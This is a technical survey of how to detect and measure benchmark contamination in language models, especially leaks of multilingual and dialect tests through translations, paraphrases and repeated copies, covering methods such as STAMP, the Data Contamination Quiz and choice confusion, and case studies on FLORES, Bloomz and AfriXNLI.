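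To see how many copies of a test set the contamination test needs, researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on data that included ten test sets of about 500 to 1,500 items each. The faster version of the test detected all seven sets that appeared ten or more times, with p-values below one in ten billion, but missed all three that appeared once. In a second experiment, detection began to work at about four copies.

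The guarantee fails if the published order is not arbitrary. To check, Oren and colleagues ran the test on BioMedLM, a model trained only on biomedical papers, and on GPT-2, which is older than the exam collection MMLU. Fourteen of MMLU's 57 files gave a positive result with at least one model, so they excluded those files. They also recommend that test creators shuffle the questions before publishing and say that they did. Shuffling takes almost no effort and would make a new dialect test easier to check.

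### Publishing one of several paraphrases

Rastogi and colleagues designed STAMP to detect a test set that occurs only once in the training data. Before publication, a language model writes several paraphrases of every item, each with its own watermark. To make the watermark, a program uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two lists before the model generates each token, and slightly raises the probability of the tokens in one list. The test's creators choose one version at random to publish and keep the others private.

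Later, they calculate a suspect model's perplexity on each version. Perplexity measures how improbable the model finds a text, so it should be lower for a version the model has trained on. For each item *i*,

*d*ᵢ = perplexity of the published version − average perplexity of the private versions

A one-sided t-test checks whether these differences are below zero on average:

*t* = *d̄* / (*s* / √*n*)

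Here *d̄* is the mean difference, *s* is the standard deviation of the differences, and *n* is the number of items. Because the same process produced every version and the published one was chosen at random, a model that has not seen the test should show no systematic difference between versions.

STAMP detected all four benchmarks, with p-values between 0.000007 and 0.0007, in the experiment where membership scores did no better than guessing. It gave no false positives on models that had not seen the published versions. About 600 items were enough, but many dialect tests contain fewer.

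The watermark strengthened the result, but STAMP detected all four benchmarks without it. For a dialect that language models write badly, speakers could therefore write two versions of each question and publish one at random. Human versions might differ more from each other, so this design might need more items. Neither form can test a benchmark that is already public, a limitation Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge.

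### A quiz for models that return only answers

Golchin and Surdeanu propose the Data Contamination Quiz (DCQ) for closed models that give no token probabilities. GPT-4 writes four versions of each of 100 items, replacing some words with synonyms. The first quiz offers these four versions and "none of these", but not the original. It reveals which positions the model tends to avoid, meaning those it chooses fewer than 20 times in 100. In the second quiz, the original replaces the version in one of these positions, and the model has to pick the exact wording used in a named dataset.

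The evaluator repeats the second quiz for each avoided position and reports the highest share of correct choices as the maximum level of contamination. The minimum corrects this share, *p*ₒ, for how often the model chose the same position in the first quiz, *p*ₑ:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

On the training part of a news dataset, GPT-4 never chose option B in the first quiz. When option B contained the original, GPT-4 chose it 88 times out of 100.

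To validate the quiz, Golchin and Surdeanu deliberately exposed GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to 1,000 items from each of two recent datasets. The maximum was 70% to 87% when all the quiz items came from the exposed set, 47% to 49% when half did, and 2% to 5% when none did.

In the quiz, picking the original counts as evidence of memory, but a model might pick it because its wording is more natural than that of the edited versions. Nik Khah found that in more than 90% of pairs, models assigned a higher probability to an author's sentence than to the same sentence with one word replaced by a near-synonym. The gap was about the same whether the original had occurred once or a hundred times in the training data. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 evidently did not pick the more natural wording on the unseen English items, but that result does not cover other models or languages.

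### What the detectors found in multilingual tests

The first broad results for multilingual tests came from the order test. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) reported signs of contamination in models of about 7 billion parameters on tests including PAWS-X, a test of recognizing paraphrases. Ahuja, Gumma and Sitaram (2024), in *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks*, then tested seven models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on seven benchmarks. They flagged 45 of the 49 model-benchmark pairs, including FLORES in every model. At their threshold of *p* < 0.0013, chance alone cannot explain so many positives.

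In 2026, Uppadhyay and colleagues checked seven open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. They applied STAMP to nine tests and DCQ to eight. For STAMP, the table shows how many combinations of model and language had a p-value below 0.05, and how many a well-calibrated method would flag by chance if nothing had leaked. The last column gives the average maximum DCQ score.

| Test | Pairs flagged by STAMP | Expected by chance | DCQ score |
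|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X (paraphrases) | 19 of 28 (67.9%) | 1 | 32.6% |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 35 of 77 (45.5%) | 4 | 30.9% |
| AfriMGSM (mathematics) | 26 of 124 (21.0%) | 6 | 18.4% |
| IndicParam (knowledge) | 3 of 69 (4.3%) | 3 | 14.7% |
| MMMLU (knowledge) | 2 of 98 (2.0%) | 5 | 19.6% |
| Global MMLU (knowledge) | 5 of 292 (1.7%) | 15 | 17.5% |
| FLORES (translation) | 15 of 1,252 (1.2%) | 63 | not tested |
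| INCLUDE (knowledge) | 3 of 308 (1.0%) | 15 | 18.8% |
| MILU (knowledge) | 0 of 77 (0.0%) | 4 | 21.7% |

PAWS-X and MGSM have the highest rates on both methods, so these two tests have probably leaked. But the STAMP figures lack the original method's guarantee. Since the tests were already public, Uppadhyay and colleagues had to compare the published items with nine new paraphrases by a large Qwen model. Rastogi and colleagues had warned against this design, because language models tend to favour text by other language models over human writing. A simple classifier could tell originals from paraphrases on four of their five datasets.

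This bias would hide leakage by making the paraphrases more probable than the published text. It could explain why several tests have fewer positives than chance would produce. Clumsy paraphrases could cause the opposite error, because the model may assign the original a higher probability without having seen it. The rates for PAWS-X and MGSM could therefore be too high, and those for the other tests too low.

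Uppadhyay and colleagues infer from these rates that older tests are more likely to have leaked, but FLORES appeared in 2021, before MGSM, and has one of the lowest rates. The low rate on INCLUDE is also weak reassurance, because four of the seven models came out before the test appeared in November 2024 or only a month later, so they had little or no chance to train on it.

Release dates also help check the detectors. IndicParam appeared in November 2025, after six of the seven models. All three of its positive STAMP results came from these older models, which suggests they are false positives, and three is about as many as expected by chance. Gemma 3 12B, released eight months before IndicParam, averaged 36.0% on the benchmark's DCQ quizzes. That score cannot be due to leakage unless the questions were already public in another form.

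Uppadhyay and colleagues treat 20% as the chance floor for DCQ because each question has five options. A model that guessed evenly would score 20%, but the quiz deliberately puts the original item in a position the model seldom picks. That is why clean items scored only 2% to 5% in the original experiments, and why Phi-4 could average 2.3% on AfriMGSM. A score of 18% could therefore reflect guessing in one model and memorization in another. To tell which, the evaluator needs the same model's score on unseen items in the same language.

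### The conflicting results on FLORES

The order test flagged FLORES in all seven models of the 2024 study, while STAMP flagged it in only 1.2% of the pairs tested in 2026. Uppadhyay and colleagues suggest that the earlier methods measured overlapping text and STAMP measures memorisation. But the order test also tests for memorisation, specifically of the order of the items. Both studies included Llama 3.1 8B, which the order test flagged on FLORES as a whole and STAMP flagged in three of 204 languages, so the choice of models does not explain the conflict either.

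A more likely explanation is that the sentences in FLORES are in a meaningful order. The dataset typically includes three to five consecutive sentences from each article, and the published files keep them in sequence. Shuffling separates pronouns such as "he" from the people they refer to, so a competent model will assign the published order a higher probability even if it was never trained on the file.

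Ahuja and colleagues report no control for this problem. One control would be to run the test on the English file with GPT-2, which is older than FLORES, so a positive result would show that the method does not work on this dataset. Another would be to shuffle whole articles while keeping the sentences within each article in order.

The 2024 study also pooled 5,000 items from all the languages of each benchmark and reported one result for each benchmark. A positive result, even if correct, would not show whether the Bhojpuri or Najdi version had leaked. If the pooled text kept each language together, shuffling would have mixed the languages, making the shuffled text less probable even without contamination.

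The STAMP result doesn't show that FLORES is clean. At a threshold of 0.05, a well-calibrated test should flag about 63 of 1,252 clean pairs, but this one flagged 15. The pairs are not independent, since every language has the same sentences, so the count could vary a good deal by chance. Still, a preference for machine-written paraphrases would produce this shortfall and also hide real contamination.

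Neither result is enough to determine whether a particular language version leaked. A developer's statement about the training data is better evidence when one exists. BLOOMZ's developers, for example, reported tuning it on FLORES data. Without such a statement, an evaluator should treat FLORES as possibly leaked.

### Why small languages are the hardest to check

DCQ and the 2026 version of STAMP both need a language model to rewrite the test items, so they depend on how well that model writes the tested language. In a small language, some paraphrases may be clumsy or change the meaning. The resulting variation in perplexity can hide a small effect of leakage. Watermarks, which depend on tokens, may also become weaker where the tokeniser breaks words into many fragments.

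The edited versions in DCQ can be too similar to the original. GPT-4.1, which wrote them for the 2026 audit, changed 48.1% of the text in the English part of Global MMLU but only 5.8% in the Amharic part of AfriMGSM. In eight of the 85 combinations of test and language, it changed less than 10% of the text, which made the quiz almost unsolvable even for a model that had memorised the items. Misspelled versions make the quiz too easy, because a model can reject them without knowing the original.

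Differences in DCQ scores between languages are hard to interpret. The average score on AfriMGSM was 45.7% in English and 15.3% in the other languages. The English questions may have leaked more often, but GPT-4.1 may also have written better alternatives in English. A low score in a small language can mean that the test is not sensitive enough to detect leakage there.

The name of the dataset in the prompt can also change the score. AfriMGSM and MGSM share English questions from the older mathematics test GSM8K, so Uppadhyay and colleagues presented 100 identical items under both names. The score changed by 1 point for Aya Expanse 8B, by 23 points for Gemma 3 12B, and by 9.7 points on average across the models. A ten-point gap between two languages is therefore weak evidence that the test data leaked more in one than in the other.

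*Shared Path* (2025) reports that models often memorise less of their training data in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. A detector that finds leakage in Hindi could therefore miss it in Bhojpuri, even if the same amount had leaked and the paraphrases were perfect.

### Validating a detector in one language

Detectors are often wrong even without these difficulties. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only 201 of 335 audit results were correct. Before trusting a detector in a dialect, an evaluator should test it on items in that dialect that a model has certainly seen and on others that it has certainly not seen.

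The evaluator first collects several hundred unseen items in the same format as the test, from offline or newly written text, as Hao and colleagues did for West Frisian. They then divide the items at random and continue training an open model on one half, mixed with ordinary text. Shihab and colleagues used this design with 700 items in each half. Random division makes the halves comparable, but the evaluator should confirm that a simple text classifier cannot tell them apart. Otherwise the detector might be responding to a difference in the texts.

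Next, the evaluator uses some of the items to choose the detector's threshold and other settings, then runs it on the rest. At a threshold of 0.05, it should flag about 5% of samples drawn from the unseen half. A much higher rate means too many false alarms, while a rate near zero suggests a bias that could hide leaks. The evaluator should also vary how many times the model trains on the seen items, because a detector that catches items the model saw ten times may miss items it saw once.

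The number of items needed depends on how far apart the detector's scores are. If *e* is the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation of the unseen scores, and α is the share of the test that leaked, then an 80% chance of detection requires about

*m* ≈ (2.486 / (α*e*))²

items, with a false positive rate of 5%. Suppose *e* is 0.36, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.60 if the scores follow a bell curve. A complete leak would then need about 48 items, but a leak of a quarter of the test would need about 760. With the 204 test sentences of SIB-200, the detector could find only leaks of about 48% or more. If the evaluator also had only 204 unseen items for comparison, the limit would rise to about 68%.

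These estimates are optimistic. The sample sizes from this formula proved unreliable in all nine experiments that passed Shihab and colleagues' validity checks. A safer method is to mix seen and unseen items in known proportions, run the detector on many mixtures the size of the real test, and count how often it detects the leak.

Finally, the evaluator has to check the detector on the model under test, which may behave differently from the one used for validation. New unseen items can reveal false positives, but if the model is closed, the evaluator should withhold some of them. Seen items can come from dialect text that is almost certainly in the training data, such as a widely copied Bible translation. If the detector misses even this text, a negative result on the real test is no evidence that the model hasn't seen it. Detecting it shows only that the detector works on text with many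 copies, and a leaked dialect test may appear in the training data just once.

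## Leakage through translations and parallel test sets

Most checks for leakage look for traces of the test's exact wording, but a model can also learn the answers in another language. Suppose a Hindi reading test leaks, and an evaluator later translates it into Bhojpuri. A model that has memorised the Hindi answers may do well on the new test if it can read enough Bhojpuri to recognise the questions. Searching the training data for the Bhojpuri sentences would find nothing. DCQ and STAMP would probably miss the leak too, because they compare different wordings of an item in one language.

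Multiple-choice tests are especially vulnerable to this kind of leakage. Translators normally keep the answer options in the same order, so a model that has learned the answer is C only has to recognise the translated question. Numbers and many names also stay the same across languages.

### Training on a translated test

Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, first demonstrated the effect by causing it deliberately. They chose three English multiple-choice tests: MMLU (exam questions), ARC-Challenge (science) and MathQA (mathematics). They used Llama 3 8B to translate the questions into Chinese, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean and Spanish. They then trained separate copies of Llama 3 8B and Qwen1.5 7B, each on one test in one language, repeating the material 36 times, and gave every copy the original English test. The table shows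 accuracy in English, with the range across the seven translations in the last column.

| Model and test | Before training (%) | Trained on the English test (%) | Trained on a translation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, MMLU | 63.8 | 98.0 | 65.3 to 80.6 |
| Llama 3, ARC-Challenge | 60.8 | 91.6 | 46.2 to 79.9 |
| Llama 3, MathQA | 42.0 | 97.8 | 81.7 to 95.1 |
| Qwen1.5, MMLU | 60.1 | 97.9 | 62.0 to 77.5 |
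| Qwen1.5, ARC-Challenge | 64.2 | 97.0 | 52.6 to 84.0 |
| Qwen1.5, MathQA | 39.0 | 95.6 | 77.0 to 90.4 |

Yao and colleagues describe the gain on MMLU as a consistent 5% to 10%, but in their results it ranges from 1.4 to 17.4 points. The gains on MathQA are much larger, probably because most of its answer options are numbers, which translation leaves unchanged. On ARC-Challenge, half of the 14 copies trained on a translation did worse than before. The researchers suspect the translations of this test were poor.

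The effect also depended on the language of the leaked test. Llama 3 scored about 80% in English after training on the French, Italian or Spanish MMLU, and 66% to 71% after training on a version in one of the three Asian languages. The German version, however, brought it to only 65%. Yao and colleagues suggest that shared vocabulary helps a leak cross between European languages. If so, a leak should cross even more easily between a standard language and its dialect, but they did not test any dialects.

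They also tried three existing checks on these models. The order test flagged one of the 42 copies trained on translations, when about two would be expected by chance. It also missed four of the six copies trained on the English tests. A second check, which hid one answer option and asked the model to supply it, could not distinguish even those six from the original models. The third check, which measured how much of the options' text a model reproduced after reading the question, detected training on the English test but not on a translation. For Llama 3 on MMLU, the figure was 10% before training, 73% after training on the English test and 2% to 5% after training on a translation.

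### Swapping in the answers to other questions

The researchers proposed a different test, called choice confusion, which replaces each question's wrong options with correct answers to other questions, then shuffles the options. This should make the questions much easier, since a question about a chemical reaction might now have a date and a legal term among its options. A model that has only memorised which answers are correct may do worse, because it has memorised every option as a correct answer.

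Llama 3 rose from 63.8% on the original MMLU to 90.1% on the modified version. The copy trained on the Spanish translation fell from 80.6% to 62.8%. In 41 of the 42 cases, the copy trained on a translation gained less than the original model or lost accuracy. The exception was Llama 3 trained on the German ARC-Challenge. Training had hardly raised its score on the English test, so there was little effect to detect.

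Contamination was harder to detect on MathQA, where the original Qwen1.5 gained 5.7 points on the modified version and the copy trained on the Japanese translation gained 4.6. Yao and colleagues suggest that numbers are difficult to memorise as correct answers without their questions. The copies also started with high scores, and a model at 95% can gain at most five points.

The results for 12 public models show that this test is easy to misread. Yao and colleagues flagged Phi-2 as possibly contaminated on MMLU because it gained only 1.2 points. But Phi-2 had scored 23.8% on the original test, below the 25% expected from guessing, so leakage had not raised its score. They also flagged GLM4 on ARC-Challenge, where it gained 5.5 points, but it had started at 86.4% and had less than 14 points to gain. Among the models they did not flag on that test, gains ranged from 8.5 to 41.7 points. Without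 a clean copy of the same model, an evaluator cannot know what gain to expect.

Choice confusion has an advantage for dialects because the test already contains all the options it needs, so nobody has to write new dialect text. It also works with models that return only answers. But it only works on multiple-choice tests, and the experiment supporting it used models of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

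### Increasing doses of Arabic

*Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* fine-tuned four small models on English questions plus 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the Arabic translation of the test, then tested them in English. It also proposed a diagnostic for such leaks, which presents each question in English, Arabic and French with the options shuffled and counts how often the model gives the same answer in all three languages. If the model guessed independently each time, this would happen for 1/4 × 1/4 = 6.25% of questions. The table gives the MMLU results for the four percentages, in order.

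| Model | Accuracy in English (%) | Same answer in all three languages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.7, 58.0, 60.0, 69.0 | 23.9, 28.3, 31.0, 30.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.3, 56.0, 56.2, 58.1 | 9.0, 57.4, 79.9, 49.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2, 38.1, 38.9, 43.1 | 17.6, 38.0, 52.6, 34.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.0, 24.4, 26.1, 28.4 | 27.4, 42.6, 72.3, 85.1 |

English accuracy rose in all four models with each increase in the share of the Arabic test added to their training data. However, larger shares also meant more training, as the paper acknowledges, so some of the gain may come from practice with exam questions. Llama's results fit this explanation. It gained 4.9 points when the researchers added a tenth of the test, but only 5.0 more when they added the rest. Recalling answers to a tenth of the questions could have raised its score by at most 6.7 points, and recall should have had a much larger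 effect with the full test. Mistral's gains of 0.3, 2.3 and 11.3 points look more like recall. Adding the same number of Arabic questions from outside the test would have separated the effects of practice and recall.

Two checks that used only English text gave little sign of the leak. Min-K%++, a refinement of Min-K%, had an AUC of 0.33 to 0.44 on MMLU, where guessing gives 0.5. The other check shuffled the options, hid a wrong one, and recorded how often the model returned the position from before the shuffle. Llama did this 64% of the time at the 50% dose, against 25% by chance, but no other model showed a comparable effect at the two higher doses.

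Agreement between languages rose in every model, but it did not track the leak's effect on accuracy. Mistral gained the most accuracy, but its agreement hardly changed. Gemma gave the same answer in all three languages 85% of the time while scoring 28.4%, close to guessing. A model that always chose option A would give the same answer in every language and get about a quarter of the questions right. Qwen's low starting agreement is unreliable because it varied widely between runs. The paper presents the measure as a diagnostic rather than proof of leakage.

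Strong models pose a further problem because they should agree across languages simply by answering correctly. A model with 90% accuracy in each of the three languages must answer at least 70% of the questions correctly in all three. High agreement would therefore be weak evidence of leakage in the strongest models of 2026.

The effect also depended on the type of test. A leaked question helps a model less when the prompt includes a passage containing the answer, as it does in XQuAD. On that test, Gemma and Llama improved with more Arabic, but Mistral's score fell from 30.2 to 11.4 with the full amount.

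### Test items that reappear in other words

A translation is one kind of semantic duplicate, a text that matches a test item in meaning but not in wording. In *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for such duplicates in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. They converted 1% of its pretraining data and all of its fine-tuning data into vectors that represent meaning. For each test item, they took the 100 closest passages, had a language model judge whether any was equivalent, and checked a sample of the judgements by hand.

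They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of problems in CodeForces, a set from programming competitions. Olmo's developers had already applied the usual filters, but these compare n-grams, so they miss duplicates with different wording. Many of the duplicates probably did not come from the tests. One MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, a common exercise which many programmers have done independently. A semantic duplicate therefore does not prove leakage the way a translated copy of a test would.

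To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues used MuSR, a reasoning test for which they had found no duplicates. They generated 500 duplicates of items from one half of the test and mixed them into a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples. After training on this set, Olmo 3 scored 16.9 points higher on that half than a copy trained on clean data. It also scored 11.4 points higher on the other half, but no higher on a related test. Two Qwen models showed similar gains on both halves.

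This complicates the design of MultiLoKo, in which half of the questions are public and half are private. If leakage of the public half also raises scores on the private half, a small difference between the two scores does not show that the test is uncontaminated. Spiesberger and colleagues studied rewritten puzzles and code rather than translations, so the size of this effect across languages is unclear.

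Their search method could help with parallel test sets, because some vector models place translations close together, as the work on PaLM's training data showed. A vector model may represent Bhojpuri badly, but an evaluator can also search with the English and Hindi versions of the same items.

### Bloomz and the memorised side of FLORES

In a parallel translation test, all source languages share the same reference translation. A model trained on the English-Tamil part of FLORES could memorise the Tamil sentences and reproduce them when asked to translate from French. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* with the 7-billion-parameter version of BLOOMZ, whose developers had used FLORES for fine-tuning. They had the model translate between all pairs of 15 languages and compared the results with those of Llama 3.1 8B.

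Bloomz scored 40 to 90 BLEU when translating into English, French, Portuguese, Vietnamese, Chinese, Malayalam, Odia and Tamil. Llama reached 30 to 40 in only a few cases. To test whether Bloomz was just very good at translation, Tan and colleagues had it translate English sentences from two other collections of Indian-language translations. The table shows its BLEU scores.

| Test set | English to Malayalam | English to Odia | English to Tamil |
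|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES | 75.4 | 69.2 | 87.6 |
| PMIndia | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Mann-ki-Baat | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Different subject matter might explain a gap of a few points, but not a drop from 88 to almost zero. This drop is the study's clearest evidence of leakage. The method requires only a second test for the same languages.

The high scores depended mainly on the target language. Bloomz scored close to zero when translating into Bambara, Fon and Kikuyu, but reached medium scores when translating from them. It had not been trained on Ewe or Maori, yet it scored above 10 when translating from them into a few languages and did better than Llama. A model can therefore appear to understand a language when it recognises just enough of a sentence to recall the reference translation in another language.

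This affects the usual advice to translate from a dialect into English. That direction avoids the problem of dialect spelling, but every dialect in FLORES has the same English reference, so a model that has memorised it could score higher on all of them. The model could even have learned the English sentences from the Wikimedia pages they came from. Bloomz scored 4 BLEU higher translating from Galician than from Spanish, and memorised English might have helped. But both languages had the same references, so something about the Galician sentences must also have made a difference.

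### Changing the source sentence

Tan and colleagues next checked whether Bloomz needed the exact source sentence to recall the reference translation. They had Llama translate the Portuguese, Assamese and Bambara versions of FLORES into other languages, then had Bloomz translate the results into Tamil. The French input, for example, had the same meaning as the French sentence in FLORES but different wording.

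Bloomz still scored above 60 BLEU when given Vietnamese, Spanish, French, English and Chinese sentences translated from Portuguese. It scored 45 to 50 with sentences translated from Assamese, which were further from the originals. Recall was minimal with sentences translated from Bambara, where Llama's translations were often unrelated to the original. But in a few cases, Bloomz scored 20 to 60 even though its input had almost no word sequences in common with the FLORES version.

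Similarity to the original wording was not enough to explain recall. Llama's direct paraphrases of the Vietnamese sentences scored 63 BLEU against the originals, compared with 31 for the sentences made from Portuguese. Yet Bloomz recalled the Tamil references better from the Portuguese-based sentences, scoring 79, compared with 62 from the direct paraphrases. Rewriting the source sentences of a leaked test therefore does not make it safe, and a model that scores highly on paraphrases may still have memorised the test.

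### Training Llama on pairs with English

The developers of Bloomz had not specified the translation directions they used, so Tan and colleagues deliberately contaminated another model, Llama. They fine-tuned it on FLORES sentences in English paired with ten other languages, in both directions, until it had memorised many of them. They then tested all 110 directions among the eleven languages, 90 of which had not been in the training data.

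BLEU rose in most of the unseen directions, by up to 16 points. The main exceptions were translations into Vietnamese and Swahili, where it mostly fell. COMET, the neural metric, fell in every direction except into Maori and Xhosa, where the scores had been poor from the start, so an evaluator using only COMET would have missed the leak. Tan and colleagues suspect that Llama reproduced some references almost perfectly, which raised BLEU, while its translations of the other sentences got worse.

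Some of the BLEU gain could come from practice with this kind of text rather than recall. Testing Llama on FLORES sentences it had not been trained on would show how much. Fine-tuning a model until it memorises a test also differs from an accidental leak in pretraining. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) simulated such leaks in models of 1 and 8 billion parameters in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*.

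### Replacing names

Llama's translations often preserved names and numbers even when they preserved little else, so Tan and colleagues tested whether these items triggered recall. About 640 of the 997 sentences contained a name, number or date. The researchers replaced either one such item or all of them in each sentence, for example changing "the Brazilian" to "the Argentine", then scored the translations against the original references.

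Bloomz lost 5 to 10 BLEU when one name was replaced and 10 to 20 when all were. Tan and colleagues conclude that replacing names is a potentially effective way to detect memorisation. But Llama, their clean control, also lost about 5 points with one name replaced and 10 with all replaced, and up to 15 for some language pairs.

Some loss is unavoidable because the reference still contains the old name. Suppose a model translates a 20-word sentence perfectly and the only difference from the reference is one new name in the middle. The name breaks one of 20 single words, two of 19 pairs, three of 18 triples and four of 17 sequences of four. BLEU is then

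100 × (19/20 × 17/19 × 15/18 × 13/17)^(1/4) ≈ 86

A model that translated the changed text correctly would thus lose 14 points, while one that ignored the change and reproduced the memorised reference would lose none. A fall in BLEU can therefore mean either that the model has stopped recalling the reference or that it was translating correctly all along. Names also make up much of the text in this test. Taguchi and colleagues found so many in FLORES+ that they suspected a system could gain points just by copying them.

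The probe needs a control model that has similar ability and has not been exposed to the test. It is not certain that even Llama is free of exposure. Ahuja and colleagues had flagged it on FLORES with the order test, though that result probably arose because the sentences are in a meaningful order. Tan and colleagues treat Llama as unexposed because there is no report that its developers used FLORES and its scores are ordinary.

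Counting the old names in the output would be more informative than BLEU. If the edited source mentions an Argentine and the French translation says *Brésilien*, the model has probably recalled the reference. An uncontaminated model could produce the old name only by guessing it from the rest of the sentence. The evaluator can also rescore the translation with the new name in the reference, but a speaker of the target language should check that the name fits the grammar.

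### Tracing AfriXNLI to its source

Researchers can find a leak by tracing a test set's origins, without running a model. AfriXNLI is a translation of part of XNLI, an older inference test, into 16 African languages. Ogunade (2026), in *Structure, Association, and Decision Value*, compared the English versions and found 1,047 of AfriXNLI's 1,050 sentence pairs word for word in XNLI's evaluation data. AfriXNLI's 450 development items came from XNLI's validation set, and its 600 test items came from XNLI's test set. AfriXNLI's documentation discloses these sources.

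It becomes a problem when a model was trained on XNLI's evaluation data, as several popular inference models were. The table gives the accuracy of three of them. The last column is each model's average test accuracy on the 15 African languages that XNLI does not include. Guessing would score 33%.

| Model | English development set | English test set | Swahili development set | Swahili test set | 15 other languages |
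|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 88.7% | 76.0% | 89.1% | 62.2% | 41.0% |
| mDeBERTa | 100.0% | 89.0% | 99.3% | 74.2% | 54.5% |
| XLM-R-large | 99.8% | 100.0% | 97.3% | 97.8% | 52.3% |

MiniLM and mDeBERTa did much better on the development sets than on the test sets because, according to their model cards, they had been trained on XNLI's development data. XLM-R-large showed almost no gap and answered every English test question correctly. Ogunade inferred that it had probably been trained on the test set too, but reported that its model card did not specify the splits. However, the training section of the card for Hugging Face's *xlm-roberta-large-xnli* lists both the validation and test sets. Similar scores on two splits therefore don't prove that the test set is uncontaminated, because both may have leaked.

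Ogunade excluded English, French and Swahili from the rest of the study. Keeping English as the high-resource baseline would have distorted any measure of transfer, because leakage in the high-resource language can make transfer look worse than it is. XLM-R-large's accuracy falls from 100% in English to 52.3% in the other languages, a performance drop of 72%. If its real English accuracy were 89%, like mDeBERTa's, the drop would be 66%.

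The effect on the 15 other languages is uncertain. XLM-R-large had been trained on the test items in XNLI's 15 languages, yet it did no better on average than mDeBERTa, whose card mentions only the development data. Perhaps XLM-R-large handled many of the African languages too poorly to benefit from that training. Scores in a dialect of German or Arabic, both of which are in XNLI, could rise much more. mDeBERTa's developers trained it on the development items but apparently not on the test items, so a higher score on the development items than on the test items in Yoruba, for example, would suggest that the leak had affected results in that language. Testing a model trained on neither set could show whether the development items were easier anyway.

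### An order for checking a parallel set

The easiest check is to find out where the items came from. The evaluator should read the test set's documentation, list every older test it draws on, and compare the source-language items with those tests by exact matching. For SIB-200 or Belebele, this leads back to FLORES and then to Wikimedia. The evaluator should then search the model's full documentation for each of these names and for the splits used, because the decisive sentence may be near the end, as it is in the XLM-R-large card.

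If the training data is open, the evaluator can search it for every language version of the test items, using embedding similarity as well as exact matching. If it is closed, the evaluator can compare accuracy on the development and test sets in each language, which takes little extra work, but only a clear gap is informative.

A fresh test in the same language, or for the same translation direction, is better evidence of contamination than any of the specialised probes. Bloomz's contamination was immediately clear from such a test, although a smaller difference in scores could be due to a difference in difficulty. Where no fresh test exists, the evaluator can swap the answer options in a multiple-choice test or replace names in a translation test, and run the same changes on a control model. If one language version is known to have leaked, the evaluator should treat the others as compromised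 until a fresh test gives similar scores.

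## How far leaked test items raise a score

An evaluator who knows that a test has leaked still needs to know how much the leak raised the score. Kocyigit and colleagues measured this increase for translation by adding test items to the pretraining data of models they trained themselves. It ranged from zero to about 30 BLEU points, depending on the model's size, its proficiency in the language, and the form, timing and number of the leaked copies.

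### Branching from a clean model

Models of 1 and 8 billion parameters were trained on the same 325 billion tokens. English text made up 60% of the mix, text in eight other languages 35%, and translations 5%. Of the eight languages, Russian had the most text, with 56 billion tokens, and Hebrew the least, with 1.4 billion.

Kocyigit and colleagues first checked whether the test items were already in the training data. They searched it for every eight-token sequence from each source sentence and its reference translation, and extended each match as far as it would go. They counted an item as leaked if the longest match covered more than 70% of the tokens in either the source or the translation. About 10% of the items were leaked, and they removed 681 from the 2023 test set of WMT, an annual translation competition, and 900 from FLORES. Those 900 were 30% of the FLORES items for the three languages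 they used. The search may have found the same 300 English sentences once for each language, which would fit the sentences' origin on Wikimedia sites.

The researchers then trained a clean model and saved it at several points. For each simulated leak, they resumed training from a saved version, using the same data in the same order except that test items replaced a few examples. This cut computing time by more than half and ensured that any difference between the resulting model and the clean one came from the leak.

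They varied the form of the leak (the source sentence alone, the reference alone, or both together in the format of the test prompt) and the number of copies (1, 10 or 100). They also varied the timing, inserting the copies 30%, 60% or 90% of the way through training, or spreading them evenly between 30% and 90%.

### Separating inflation from learning

Training on leaked test items can also make a model better at translating, because the items are good translations. To find out how much of a gain was genuine, Kocyigit and colleagues also tested the models on WMT 2024, which they had kept out of the training data. Better translation should raise the scores on both tests, while recall should raise only the score on WMT 2023. The difference between the two gains is therefore an estimate of how much recall inflated the WMT 2023 score.

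The table shows the gains in BLEU for the larger model after it saw paired items late in training.

| Direction | Leaked test, 1 copy | Unleaked test, 1 copy | Leaked test, 100 copies | Unleaked test, 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 3.4 | 1.1 | 16.6 | 2.1 |
| English to Russian | 1.6 | 2.2 | 12.2 | 3.7 |
| English to Ukrainian | 2.4 | 1.9 | 18.3 | 2.9 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 2.3 | 1.2 | 17.0 | 2.2 |

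With 100 copies, the German score rose from 31.0 to 47.6, and about 14.5 of those 16.6 points were inflation. With one copy, scores in the four directions rose by an average of 2.4 points on the leaked test and 1.6 on the unleaked one, so roughly two thirds of the gain on the leaked test may have been real learning.

These estimates are rough. Kocyigit and colleagues could train with only one random starting point and one order of the training data, and scores for individual languages also varied between stopping points. They therefore focus on averages, and a difference of about a point in the table means little. They also warn that equal differences in BLEU do not represent equal differences in quality at different score levels. The clean model scored 31 on the German part of WMT 2023 and 24 on that of WMT 2024, so subtracting one gain from the other gives only an approximation.

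Across all conditions, paired leaks raised scores by up to about 9 points in the smaller model and 30 in the larger one, and the average effect was 2.5 times as large in the larger model. Model size may not be the only reason for the difference. A common rule recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter, and 325 billion tokens is twice that amount for the larger model but 16 times that amount for the smaller one. The smaller model therefore had far more other text, relative to its size, to dilute the leak.

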